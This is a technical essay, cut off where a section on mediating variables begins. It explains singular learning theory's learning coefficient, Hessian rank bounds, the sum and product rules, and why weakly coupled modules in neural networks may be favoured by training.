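# Weakly Coupled Network Components and Flat Directions in the Loss

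## Flat directions in the loss and the learning coefficient

A neural network whose parts interact through only a few variables has more ways to change its parameters without changing its outputs than a network whose parts all depend on one another. Training favors solutions with many such ways, so it should tend to produce networks made of weakly coupled parts. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for this claim, and calls its argument heuristic. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations which algorithm it runs. If the claim holds, researchers can hope to do this one part at a time.

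### Parameters, minima and free directions

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit acts on a unit in the next layer. The list of all N parameters is written θ, and the network's output on an input x is written f_θ(x). The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of data, for instance the average squared difference between its outputs and the right answers. Training lowers the loss by making many small changes to θ. Each θ is a point in an N-dimensional space, the loss is the height above that point, and a minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than at any nearby point.

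A free direction is a direction in that space along which the loss stays at its minimum. Some free directions exist in every network of a given design. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling every weight into the unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Other free directions depend on what the network has learned. Suppose that on the training data one unit's activation (the value it outputs) always equals a fixed weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer. Then a unit in the next layer will receive the same total input if its weight on the first unit is reduced slightly and its weights on the others are adjusted to compensate. If the next layer has 100 units, each can be adjusted separately, so one such dependence gives 100 free directions.

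In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, calls the flat directions that come from a network's architecture boring because every solution has them. He says the interesting ones are those that vary between solutions, because only they can cause one solution to be favored over another.

A module is a part of a network whose activations depend on each other more than on the rest of the network. For example, a network might receive two unrelated photographs side by side and label both. If half of its units handled the left photograph and the other half handled the right, each half would be a module. The network could also mix both photographs through all of its units and still output the correct labels. The claim is about which of these two networks training is more likely to produce.

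### The volume of low-loss parameters

Counting free directions works only when every direction is either perfectly flat or properly curved. Minima of neural networks also have directions in between, along which the loss rises extremely slowly. Singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe and his students, handles these cases by measuring volume instead of counting directions.

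Choose a small number ε, the loss cutoff. V(ε) is the volume of the set of parameters whose loss lies less than ε above the minimum. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and Watanabe showed that it always does so according to one formula:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is the multiplicity. In the simplest cases m is 1, so the logarithm drops out, leaving a pure power law. On a plot of log V against log ε, the slope approaches λ as ε shrinks to 0. When m is greater than 1, the slope converges slowly, because it differs from λ by about (m − 1)/|log ε|.

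With a single parameter w between −1 and 1 the calculation takes one line:

| Loss near the minimum | Parameters with loss below ε | V(ε) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | \|w\| < ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | \|w\| < ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| the same for every w | all of them | 2 | 0 |

Consider the interval of parameter values whose loss is below a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the interval's width from 0.2 to 0.02 when the loss is w², but only from 0.63 to 0.2 when the loss is w⁴. The width doesn't change for the flat parameter.

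The steepness of the valley has no effect on λ. For a loss of 100w², the interval is a tenth as wide as for w² at every cutoff, but the exponent is still 1/2. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version: a smooth, invertible change of variables multiplies V(ε) by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it doesn't change λ or m. The ReLU rescaling above is such a change of variables, so it can make a minimum look sharp or gentle by any measure based on curvature without changing λ or the function the network computes.

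### Half an effective parameter count

If the loss is quadratic in all N parameters, the set with loss below ε is an N-dimensional ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(N/2), so λ = N/2. If N_free of the parameters don't affect the loss, they add nothing to the exponent, and λ = (N − N_free)/2. 2λ therefore acts as an effective parameter count, equal here to the number of parameters that affect the loss. The count can also be fractional. For example, a parameter that enters the loss as w⁴ counts as half a parameter.

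Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of information. Specifying a region of volume V(ε) inside a larger region of volume V₀ takes −log₂(V(ε)/V₀) bits. Once ε is small, each further halving adds λ bits. That is five bits for an ordinary model with ten parameters, and fewer for a heavily degenerate model of the same size, which has many free directions.

A complicated function can have a low λ. Lau and colleagues show this with a contrived model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Around w = 0, where the model outputs the lookup table, the squared error grows like w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. Around w = 1, where it outputs the identity, λ is 1/2. The lookup table is much more complicated than the identity, yet its λ is much lower, because λ measures how precisely the parameters of a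 particular parametrization have to be set to yield a function. Lau and colleagues think it possible that λ is closer to the complexity of the function in neural networks, whose parameters act more like source code than like tuning knobs, but they leave that to future work.

### One solution at a time

A loss can have several minima of different kinds. The loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ reaches zero at w = −1, where it is locally quadratic, and at w = 1, where it is locally quartic. Near −1 the exponent is 1/2 and near 1 it is 1/4. For small ε nearly all of the volume lies around w = 1, so the learning coefficient of the whole line is 1/4. The forum introduction *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* states the general rule: the smallest local exponent dominates. ("RLCT", for real log canonical threshold, is the algebraic geometers' name for λ.)

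Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a single trained network by restricting V(ε) to a small ball around its solution. The solution must be a minimum within the ball, and no other minimum in the ball may be more degenerate.

### The behavioral loss

Bushnaq and colleagues do not apply the LLC to the loss that the network was trained on. They fix the trained network, with parameters θ*, as a reference and define the behavioral loss as the mean squared difference between its outputs and those of a network with other parameters θ, over the n training inputs:

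L_B(θ) = (1/n) · Σ_x ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

The behavioral loss is used only to measure the region around θ*, not for training, and it avoids two problems with the training loss. First, when a network fits its data imperfectly, a region of equal training loss can contain different functions. For example, a network whose answer is too high by 1 has the same squared error as one whose answer is too low by 1. V(ε) would count all these functions as versions of one solution, whereas the behavioral loss is zero only where the outputs match those of θ* on every training input. Second, the LLC makes sense only at a minimum, and researchers often study networks whose training stopped before reaching one. The behavioral loss has a minimum at θ* by construction. Squared error is convenient but not essential; for a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest the KL divergence, which measures how much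 two probability distributions differ.

The effective parameter count is twice the local learning coefficient (LLC) of the behavioral loss, measured at a finite cutoff ε instead of in the limit ε → 0. The finite cutoff matters when couplings are weak but not zero.

Matching a function on every input is stricter than matching its average error, so the LLC of the behavioral loss is at least as high as that of the training loss. If the training loss is squared error and the network reproduces its training labels exactly, the two losses are the same function and have the same LLC.

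### Why a lower λ should win

Bayesian learning gives a reason to expect a preference for low λ. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and reweights each one by how well it predicts the n data points seen so far. The total weight of the settings near a solution θ* is the integral of exp(−n·L_n(θ)) times the prior over that neighbourhood, where L_n is the average negative log-likelihood of the data. Only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much, so the integral is roughly exp(−n·L_n(θ*)) times their volume V(1/n), which shrinks like n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of the weight is the free energy, F_n ≈ n·L_n(θ*) + λ·log n, with a correction of −(m − 1)·log log n when the multiplicity m exceeds 1. The solution with the lowest free energy therefore has the most weight. Suppose one solution has a λ that is 5 lower than another's (ten fewer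 effective parameters) but an average loss that is 0.001 higher. At n = 10,000, the higher loss raises its free energy by 10 and the lower λ reduces it by 5 × log 10,000, about 46, so the learner gives it more weight. At n = 100,000, the increase is 100 and the reduction about 58, so the other solution gets more weight. Among solutions that fit equally well, the one with the lowest λ always gets the most weight once n is large enough.

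Networks, however, learn by stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small downhill steps, each computed from a small sample of the data, rather than by Bayesian updating. Lau and colleagues note that the result is rigorously proven only for the Bayesian case, but suspect that it also holds for gradient descent. Murfet, in the AXRP interview, likewise says that extending the result to gradient descent has no rigorous justification, and treats the extension as a prediction to test empirically. Another gap is that the free energy contains the λ of the training loss, while the argument about modules counts free directions of the behavioral loss, and the two are certain to agree only when the fit is perfect.

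### Reading λ off the Hessian

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network of any substantial size, so the argument about modules uses the Hessian to count free directions. The Hessian is the N × N matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the minimum. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along N perpendicular directions, and its rank r is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. For the behavioral loss, the Hessian is, up to a constant factor, the sum over all training inputs and output units of the outer product of the output's gradient with itself. Its rank is therefore the number of linearly independent ways in which a small change of parameters can alter the outputs on the training data.

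When the set of minima is smooth and the loss is quadratic in every direction that leaves it, the rule is exact:

λ = r/2

Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves a version of this for polynomial networks, whose units raise their input to a fixed power. If the rank r is the same at every nearby parameter setting, coordinates can be chosen so that the output depends on only r of them, and the loss lies between two constant multiples of the sum of their squares. The volume then scales as ε^(r/2), with multiplicity 1.

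Outside that case the rank alone can mislead. For w⁴ the Hessian at zero vanishes, so r = 0, and half the rank would imply an effective parameter count of zero for a parameter that plainly affects the loss. What survives is a pair of bounds:

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (N − r)/4

The Hessian has N − r zero eigenvalues. Bushnaq's forum post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (2024) proves the upper bound and treats the lower bound as a known result. A comment on the post sketches why the lower bound holds. Near the minimum, a suitable change of coordinates splits the loss into a sum of r squares plus a function g of the remaining N − r coordinates. The squares contribute r/2 to λ, and the contribution of g cannot be negative.

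The upper bound follows from a limit on how fast g can grow. It has no quadratic part, because all of the curvature is in the squares. It has no cubic part either, because a cubic would take the loss below its minimum on one side. So g rises at most like the fourth power of the distance, and each remaining direction adds at most 1/4, the amount w⁴ would add. Bushnaq's proof reaches the same result by rescaling the Bayesian integral. The first version of his post had a 3 in the denominator instead of a 4, and Dmitry Vaintrob spotted the improvement.

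He also wrote that he had not found the upper bound in the literature but might have missed it. Graziani cites the same inequality, for losses that are sums of squares, from a corollary in another work, so the post may not be its first appearance. Kurumadani's *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) restates an older, looser bound from Watanabe's 2009 book, under which λ is at most half the number of parameters that are not free. For w⁴, this bound is 1/2, while the Hessian bound is 1/4, the correct value of λ.

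Graziani's smallest example shows both regimes in one network. The network has one input, one hidden unit that squares its input, and two weights a and b, and it outputs b·a²·x². If the reference network outputs x², the minima are the points with b·a² = 1, which form smooth curves. The Hessian has rank 1 everywhere on them, and λ = 1/2. If the reference network outputs zero, the behavioral loss is proportional to a⁴b², and the minima are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Every second derivative of the loss vanishes there, so the bounds allow any λ from 0 to 1/2. The true value is 1/4. Without the squaring, the network outputs a·b·x and the loss is proportional to a²b². At the origin, λ is then 1/2, the upper bound, and the multiplicity is 2.

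An example from ordinary statistics has all three kinds of direction. Kurumadani considers the number of heads in two flips of one coin, chosen at random from a pair. The three parameters are the bias of each coin and the probability of picking the first. Suppose the true coin is fair. If both coins in the model are also fair, the picking probability makes no difference, so it is a free direction. Kurumadani's change of coordinates turns the loss into one quadratic term and one quartic term, plus higher-order terms, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = 3/4. The Hessian has rank 1 and two zero eigenvalues, which bounds λ between 1/2 and 1. Removing the free parameter first leaves one zero eigenvalue and lowers the upper bound to 3/4, which is exact. Graziani also sharpens the general bound by first removing the symmetries of the architecture.

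The bounds are tighter when fewer eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero. In a network with 1,000 parameters and a Hessian of rank 900, the effective parameter count must lie between 900 and 950. With rank 100, it could be anywhere from 100 to 550.

### Where the claim comes from

In 2022, an AI Safety Camp group set out to explain why networks become modular. Living things have separate organs, but neural networks evolved with genetic algorithms usually weren't modular. The leading explanation for modularity in biology was that environments change one part at a time, which favors designs with separable parts. The group tried to reproduce the best-known experiment behind this explanation, a 2005 study by Kashtan and Alon with tiny neural networks, but their networks didn't become modular. One of the ideas they listed to test next was that modular solutions sit in broader minima.

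*Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, August 2022), a post in the same series, related the breadth of minima to the independent features in a network, using a second-order approximation of the loss. The 2024 Apollo paper replaced this second-order measure of breadth with the learning coefficient, which also covers quartic valleys and crossings, and it devoted a section to modules. Bushnaq and colleagues claim there that networks with modules have a lower LLC "all else equal", but they allow that a particular network without modules may have a lower LLC than a particular network with them, and that some tasks may have no modular solution with low loss.

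## Why the learning coefficients of independent models add

If we treat two models with separate parameters and separate losses as one model, the combined model's learning coefficient is exactly the sum of the two models' coefficients. The analysis of modular networks starts from this result.

### The sum rule

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two models, and let K₁(θ₁) and K₂(θ₂) be their losses, each measured from its minimum so that it is never negative. The sum rule has two conditions. The loss of the combined model must be K₁ + K₂, and its prior (the probability density over parameter settings before any data arrive) must be a product φ₁(θ₁)·φ₂(θ₂). Then

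λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1

A comment on *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* traces the rule for λ to Remark 7.2.3 of Watanabe's 2009 textbook. *Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity* (2019) also lists the rule among the properties it takes from that book.

The proof uses the Bayesian integral behind the free energy:

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−n·K(θ)) φ(θ) dθ

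For large n this integral behaves like C · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), where C is a constant. When the loss is a sum, the exponential is a product of exp(−n·K₁) and exp(−n·K₂). The prior is also a product, so the integral over both sets of parameters splits into two separate integrals, and Z(n) = Z₁(n)·Z₂(n). Multiplying the two approximations gives

Z(n) ≈ C₁C₂ · n^(−(λ₁+λ₂)) · (log n)^(m₁+m₂−2)

The power of 1/n is the sum of the two learning coefficients. The powers of the logarithm also add, so m − 1 = (m₁ − 1) + (m₂ − 1), which gives m = m₁ + m₂ − 1.

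The same result follows from volumes, without a Bayesian learner. If K₁ + K₂ is below ε, then each loss is below ε. Conversely, if each loss is below ε/2, the sum is below ε. The volume for the combined model therefore lies between two products:

V₁(ε/2)·V₂(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε)·V₂(ε)

Halving the cutoff changes a power law only by a constant factor, so the upper and lower bounds on V(ε) shrink at the same rate, and V(ε) must shrink at that rate too. V(ε) is not exactly V₁(ε)·V₂(ε), because the sum of the two losses must stay below the cutoff, but Z(n) does factor exactly at every n. As a result, effective parameter counts measured from the volumes at a finite cutoff add exactly when both volumes are pure power laws and only approximately otherwise.

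We can check the sum rule on the loss w₁² + w₂⁴. The first term has λ = 1/2 and the second has λ = 1/4, so the rule gives λ = 3/4 for the whole loss. With a flat prior, the integrals of exp(−nw₁²) and exp(−nw₂⁴) are about 1.77·n^(−1/2) and 1.81·n^(−1/4), so their product shrinks like n^(−3/4). The area of the region where w₁² + w₂⁴ is below ε is about 3.50·ε^(3/4). At ε = 0.01 the area is 0.111. This lies between 0.075, the area where each term is below ε/2, and 0.126, the area where each term is below ε.

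Two independent copies of the network that outputs a·b·x, with a reference that outputs zero, show how multiplicities combine. Each copy has learning coefficient λ = 1/2 and multiplicity m = 2. Together they have λ = 1 and m = 3, so the volume of parameters with loss below ε shrinks like ε·(log ε)² as ε goes to zero.

The rule depends on the losses being non-negative. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) considers the function x² + y² + t·z², where t is a fixed number. If t is positive, the exponent is 3/2, with 1/2 from each square. If t is negative, the exponent is 1, because the third term can cancel the first two, which makes the function zero on a whole cone instead of at a single point. Complex numbers allow the same cancellation even when t is positive, since the square of an imaginary number is negative. This is why the corresponding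 rule for complex functions in *Which powers of holomorphic functions are integrable?* (2008) caps the sum at 1. A squared error cannot be negative, so neither exception applies.

### The product rule

Losses that multiply behave differently. If the loss is K₁(θ₁)·K₂(θ₂), then λ is the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂.

The proof uses another description of λ. For a non-negative loss K, λ is the largest power s up to which the integral of 1/K^s near the minima stays finite. For example, when K = w² in one dimension, the integral of 1/w^(2s) is finite for s below 1/2. When the loss is a product K₁K₂, the integral splits into the integral of 1/K₁^s times the integral of 1/K₂^s. As s increases, the product becomes infinite as soon as one factor does, so its λ is the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, both factors become infinite at the same s and the multiplicities add. Otherwise, the multiplicity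 is that of the factor with the smaller λ.

The function w₁²·w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4, while w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 3/4. The sum is near zero only where both terms are, but the product is near zero wherever either factor is. Weights in series produce products, as in a·b·x, where the output is zero if either weight is zero.

The product rule also gives λ in general. Watanabe (2024) explains in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* that a theorem by Hironaka guarantees coordinates in which any analytic loss becomes a product of even powers near its minima. The change of coordinates multiplies volume by a factor that is also a product of powers. A coordinate u that enters the loss as u^(2k) and the volume factor as u^h contributes (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest such number. For w₁² + w₂⁴, substitute w₁ = t²p and w₂ = t. The loss becomes t⁴·(p² + 1) and the volume factor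 is t², so the coordinate t contributes (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4, as before.

### When a network's loss splits into a sum

A network can consist of two modules that read different parts of the input and write to different outputs, like the network that labels two photographs side by side. The squared error of a list of outputs is the sum of the squared errors of its entries, so the behavioral loss of such a network is the loss of the first module's outputs plus the loss of the second's. If these two terms depend on separate parameters, the sum rule applies. Bushnaq and colleagues start from this case, with all cross weights (the parameters that connect activations of different modules) held at zero.

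The two modules' inputs do not have to be statistically independent. Even if the left photograph always shows the same animal as the right one, the average total squared error is still the sum of the two modules' average squared errors.

The condition that the prior factors is also mild. Independent Gaussian priors on the weights and flat priors both satisfy it. Many other priors don't, but Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that multiplying the prior by a smooth positive function changes neither λ nor m near a given point. Any smooth prior that is positive around the solution therefore gives the same λ and m as a flat prior. This result doesn't cover priors that vanish or diverge at the solution.

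Parameters that both modules use are a more serious problem. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same weights at every position of an image, so those weights would process both photographs. In the simplest case, both losses equal w² for the same w. Their sum is 2w², which has λ = 1/2, while the sum rule would give 1.

Sharing parameters can also make λ larger than the sum. One example has four parameters x, y, t and z, with K₁ = (z − x² − y² − t²)² and K₂ = z². Each loss alone is zero on a smooth three-dimensional surface and has λ = 1/2. The two surfaces touch only at the origin, so all four parameters have to be near zero for both losses to be small. The total loss lies between constant multiples of z² + (x² + y² + t²)², which has λ = 1/2 + 3/4 = 5/4.

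With complex numbers, the exponent for shared variables is at most the sum of the separate exponents, as Mustaţă (2011) proves in *IMPANGA lecture notes on log canonical thresholds*. He treats the case with shared variables as a slice through the case with separate variables, and uses the fact that slicing never raises the complex exponent. Jaudon shows that slicing can raise the real exponent. The function x² + y² + z² + w³ has real exponent 1, and its slice at w = 0 has real exponent 3/2.

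### One softmax for both modules

Classification networks usually end in a softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides the results by their sum to give probabilities. The behavioral loss is then the KL divergence. If each module has its own softmax, the joint probability of two labels is the product of their probabilities, so the KL divergences add and the loss splits as before.

Now suppose that a single softmax covers twenty labels, ten scored by each module, and the network has to pick one. The KL divergence on an input has three parts:

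KL = KL(which group of ten) + P₁·KL(within the first group) + P₂·KL(within the second group)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the reference network gives to the two groups, so they do not change with θ. The second part depends only on the first module, and the third part depends only on the second module. The first part depends on both modules, because a group's probability depends on how its scores compare with the other group's. This prevents the loss from splitting into a separate term for each module.

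It also creates a new free direction. If both modules raise all their scores by the same amount, no probability changes. In the extreme case, each module has one parameter, a or b, which is its only score. The probabilities depend only on a − b, so near the reference the loss is proportional to the square of the change in a − b, and λ = 1/2. Squared error on the two scores would give λ = 1.

How much λ can fall depends on whether the modules read the same input. If they read different inputs and every combination of those inputs occurs, the amount that both modules add to their scores must be the same for every input, because neither module has access to the other's input. This leaves at most one such direction, and when the loss on the scores is quadratic, λ falls by at most 1/2. If both modules read the same input, the common amount can vary with the input in any way that both modules can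 produce, and λ can fall further.

### Two modules that add into one output

In many networks, several parts write to the same place. Each layer of a transformer, for instance, adds its output to a running total. So let the network output g₁(θ₁, x) + g₂(θ₂, x), with separate parameters. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the changes in the two terms relative to the reference network, and K₁ and K₂ for the averages of δ₁² and δ₂² over the data. The behavioral loss is the average of (δ₁ + δ₂)²:

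L = K₁ + K₂ + 2ρ·√(K₁K₂)

Here ρ is the average of δ₁δ₂ divided by √(K₁K₂). It is a correlation between the two output changes, computed without subtracting their means, and lies between −1 and 1.

For any two modules with separate parameters that add into one output, λ ≤ λ₁ + λ₂. Since 2√(K₁K₂) is at most K₁ + K₂, the loss L is at most 2(K₁ + K₂), and the factor 2 does not affect λ. A lower loss cannot have a higher λ, because at least as many parameter settings fall below any cutoff; *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves this from the integral of powers of the loss.

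For λ to equal λ₁ + λ₂, the two changes must not be able to cancel almost completely. If ρ never falls below −c near the solution, for some fixed c less than 1, then L is at least (1 − c)(K₁ + K₂). The loss then lies between two constant multiples of K₁ + K₂, so λ = λ₁ + λ₂, and the multiplicities follow the sum rule too. Only negative correlation can break the rule. But each module can usually change its output in either direction, and reversing one of the changes turns a correlation near 1 into one near −1. In that case, the correlation must stay away from both extremes.

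The simplest model whose learning coefficients don't add is y = (a + b)x. If one weight is held fixed, the loss is quadratic in the other, and λ = 1/2. When both weights vary, the output depends only on a + b, so raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change it. λ is therefore 1/2 instead of 1, the sum of the two coefficients.

Additivity fails abruptly in the limit of small ε but gradually at a finite cutoff. Let y = a·x₁ + b·x₂, where the two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. When −1 < r < 1, λ = 1. At r = 1 the inputs are identical and λ drops to 1/2. But at r = 0.99 and a cutoff of 0.01, the weights can each move by 0.7 in opposite directions and only by 0.05 in the same direction. If the parameters range over a region of size 1 or so, that cutoff barely constrains movement in opposite directions.

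Hidden units in the same layer are the smallest modules of this kind. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) works through a network with four tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) when the data come from a single unit, tanh(x). One unit reproduces the data and the other three have zero weights. To leading order, changing the active unit's two weights changes the output by a combination of tanh(x) and x·tanh′(x), where tanh′ is the slope of tanh, and changing the other three units' weights changes it by a combination of x, x³ and x⁵. These five functions are linearly independent, so changes in the active unit's output cannot cancel changes in the output of the other three. The learning coefficients of the two groups therefore add, and the active unit contributes 1.

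Within the spare group, the sum rule fails. A single spare unit outputs a·tanh(b·x), which has a loss close to a multiple of a²b² and λ = 1/2, so three independent spare units would have λ = 3/2. Together their output is approximately

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃)·x − (a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ + a₃b₃³)·x³/3 + …

Settings with all three b's below ε^(1/6) make up a fraction of the volume proportional to ε^(1/2), and in them the cubic term contributes at most about ε to the loss. For the linear term to stay that small too, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ must lie below ε^(1/2), which holds for a fraction of about ε^(1/3) of these settings. The low-loss volume is therefore at least proportional to ε^(5/6), so λ for the three spare units is at most 5/6. For the whole network, λ is at most 11/6, compared with 5/2 for four units that could not compensate for each other.

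Restricting the signs of the weights can restore the sum rule. *Variational Approximation Error in Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2018) studies a model that approximates an M × N matrix by a sum of H pieces, each the outer product of a column u and a row v with no negative entries. When the true matrix is zero, the loss of one piece is the squared length of u times the squared length of v, so the product rule gives λ = min(M, N)/2 if the prior is flat near zero. The pieces add into the same matrix, but their learning coefficients still add to H·min(M, N)/2 because non-negative pieces can't cancel. With M = N = 1 and H = 2, the model is y = (ab + cd)x and λ = 1. If the weights can also be negative, ab can cancel cd, and λ is only 1/2 because the settings with ab + cd = 0 form a three-dimensional surface that is smooth except at the origin.

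### Redundant modules

Two modules are redundant when they do the same job and their outputs add. In the linear example, y = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_k)x has λ = 1/2 for every k because only the sum of the weights affects the output, while k weights with separate outputs have λ = k/2. Redundant modules can therefore be more degenerate than independent ones.

Interaction between modules lowers λ by less when the modules are nonlinear. Suppose a network outputs tanh(ax) + tanh(bx), with the reference at a = b = 1. Raising a and lowering b by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, but changes it to second order because tanh is curved. The loss is therefore quadratic in the sum of the two changes and quartic in their difference, which gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, compared with λ = 1 for two independent units of this kind.

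Redundancy between modules lowers λ by adding free directions that move weights in more than one module at once. In y = (a + b)x, where a and b are in different modules, neither weight has a free direction of its own, but increasing a and decreasing b by the same amount leaves y unchanged. Counting only the directions inside each module omits this joint direction. This is consistent with the statement by Bushnaq and colleagues that, for a given set of free directions, the effective parameter count is lowest when the directions do not interact, meaning that moving along one does not stop another from being free. Their statement applies to a fixed set of directions, and redundancy adds directions to the set.

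Redundant modules also compute less, since copies of one weight together do only one of the k jobs that k weights with separate outputs can do. A lower λ for the copies is therefore weak evidence of how training would arrange a network for a task that needs all k jobs.

### Bookkeeping and comparison

Under the sum rule, the effective parameter counts of two separate modules add, and so do their degrees of freedom. Suppose each module has 1,000 parameters, and their effective parameter counts are 300 and 500. The combined network has 2,000 parameters, an effective count of 800, and 1,200 degrees of freedom, 700 from the first module and 500 from the second. Being separate doesn't make either module simpler, and the same rule would hold for two very complicated modules.

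If modular networks have the claimed advantage, a coupled network that does the same task should have an effective count above 800. The sum rule does not imply this, and coupling can lower the count by letting modules share computation. Suppose a network has to report both the age and the mood of the person in a photograph, and both answers require finding the face, which takes 50 effective parameters. Two separate modules need two face detectors, which take 100 in total. Because the modules have separate outputs, neither detector can compensate for changes in the other, so their redundancy does not reduce this total. If the mood module instead reads the position of the face from the age module, the network needs only one detector, plus whatever the connection adds. Whether the coupled network has the lower count depends on how many free directions the connection removes.

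Statisticians make a comparison of this kind when they learn Bayesian networks from data. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables each variable depends on directly, together with a table of probabilities for each variable. If no data are missing, the probability of the data is a product with one factor per variable. If the priors on the tables are also independent, the integral over all the tables splits into one integral per variable, by the same step that gave Z = Z₁·Z₂. The score of a diagram is the logarithm of this integral, so it is a sum with one term per variable.

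Two yes-or-no variables with no arrow between them have two free probabilities, one for each variable. An arrow from the first to the second makes it three, because the second variable then needs one probability for each value of the first. Both diagrams are ordinary models without free directions, so λ is 1 without the arrow and 3/2 with it. If the variables are independent, both diagrams can fit the data, and the arrow lowers the score by about half of log n, or 4.6 at n = 10,000. If they are dependent, the arrow improves the fit by an amount that grows in proportion to n and eventually outweighs this penalty.

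In this example, the sum rule comes with a comparison between independent and coupled models, which the argument about neural networks still needs. The diagram with the arrow has an extra parameter, so the parameter count shows how much the coupling raises the learning coefficient. In a neural network, a modular solution and a coupled solution are points in the same parameter space, with the same number of parameters. Any increase due to coupling therefore has to come from free directions that the modular solution has and the coupled one lacks.

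## How a coupling through few variables removes free directions

A connection between two modules can remove free directions in two ways. It can stop a direction from being free at all, or it can leave two directions free individually but not together. Bushnaq and colleagues start from the second case and call such directions interacting.

### Free directions that interact

A set of free directions is non-interacting if moving along one never affects whether the others are free. For example, the loss w₁² over three parameters w₁, w₂ and w₃ has two non-interacting free directions. The loss is minimal whenever w₁ is zero, whatever the values of w₂ and w₃, so the minima fill a plane.

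The loss w₁²w₂² also has two free directions at the origin, because either parameter can change while the other stays at zero. But the loss rises if both change, so the minima are the two coordinate axes. The product rule gives λ = 1/2 and an effective parameter count of 1, so the two free directions give only one degree of freedom (the number of parameters minus the effective count).

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has a weaker interaction. Its minima form the same cross, but its λ is only 1/4, which leaves 1.5 degrees of freedom. The table compares these losses when both parameters range from −1 to 1, a square of area 4.

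| Loss | λ | Degrees of freedom | Area with loss below 0.01 | Area with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero everywhere | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.13 | 0.76 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.22 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The loss w₁²w₂², whose minima form a cross, has the same λ as w₁², which has only one free direction. The cross has a larger low-loss area because its multiplicity is 2, but at small cutoffs the two areas shrink at almost the same rate.

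Two free directions always leave at least one degree of freedom between them. A nonnegative analytic loss that is zero on both axes must contain the factor w₁²w₂². Near the origin it is therefore at most a constant times w₁²w₂², so its λ is at most 1/2. Higher powers bring the total closer to two. For example, w₁²w₂²⁰ leaves 1.9 degrees of freedom.

The Hessian bound gives a similar limit for larger sets. Each zero eigenvalue of the Hessian adds at most 1/4 to λ, or half an effective parameter, so interactions among F free directions can remove at most F/2 degrees of freedom. The ten-parameter loss Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢ²wⱼ² reaches this limit. It is zero only when at most one parameter is nonzero, so its minima are ten lines through the origin. This set has dimension one, but λ is 10/4, which leaves five degrees of freedom. The dimension of the set of minima can thus greatly understate the number of degrees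 of freedom.

The Hessian is zero at such a crossing, so it can't distinguish w₁²w₂⁴ from w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) points out. But λ differs between them, at 1/4 for the product and 1/2 for the sum.

### Modules without a connection

Return to two modules side by side, where module 1 reads the input x₁ and module 2 reads x₂. Bushnaq and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups: θ₁ inside module 1, θ₂ inside module 2, and the cross weights θ₁↔₂. They split the behavioral loss in the same way:

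L_B = L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂) + L₁↔₂(θ₁, θ₂, θ₁↔₂)

L₁↔₂ contains all the loss terms that depend on more than one group, and it is zero as long as the cross weights are zero. Then moving along a free direction of module 1 keeps L₁ at zero and does not change L₂, so every free direction of module 2 stays free. Any minimum of L₁ combined with any minimum of L₂ is a minimum of the whole loss.

This rules out a cross with one axis in each module. If w₁ were free in module 1 and w₂ free in module 2, every combination of their values would be a minimum, so the minima would fill the plane. Separating the modules does not stop directions within the same module from interacting.

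### Mediating variables

Suppose some cross weights are nonzero, so that module 2 takes some of module 1's activations as input. These activations, v₁ to v_m, are the mediating variables.

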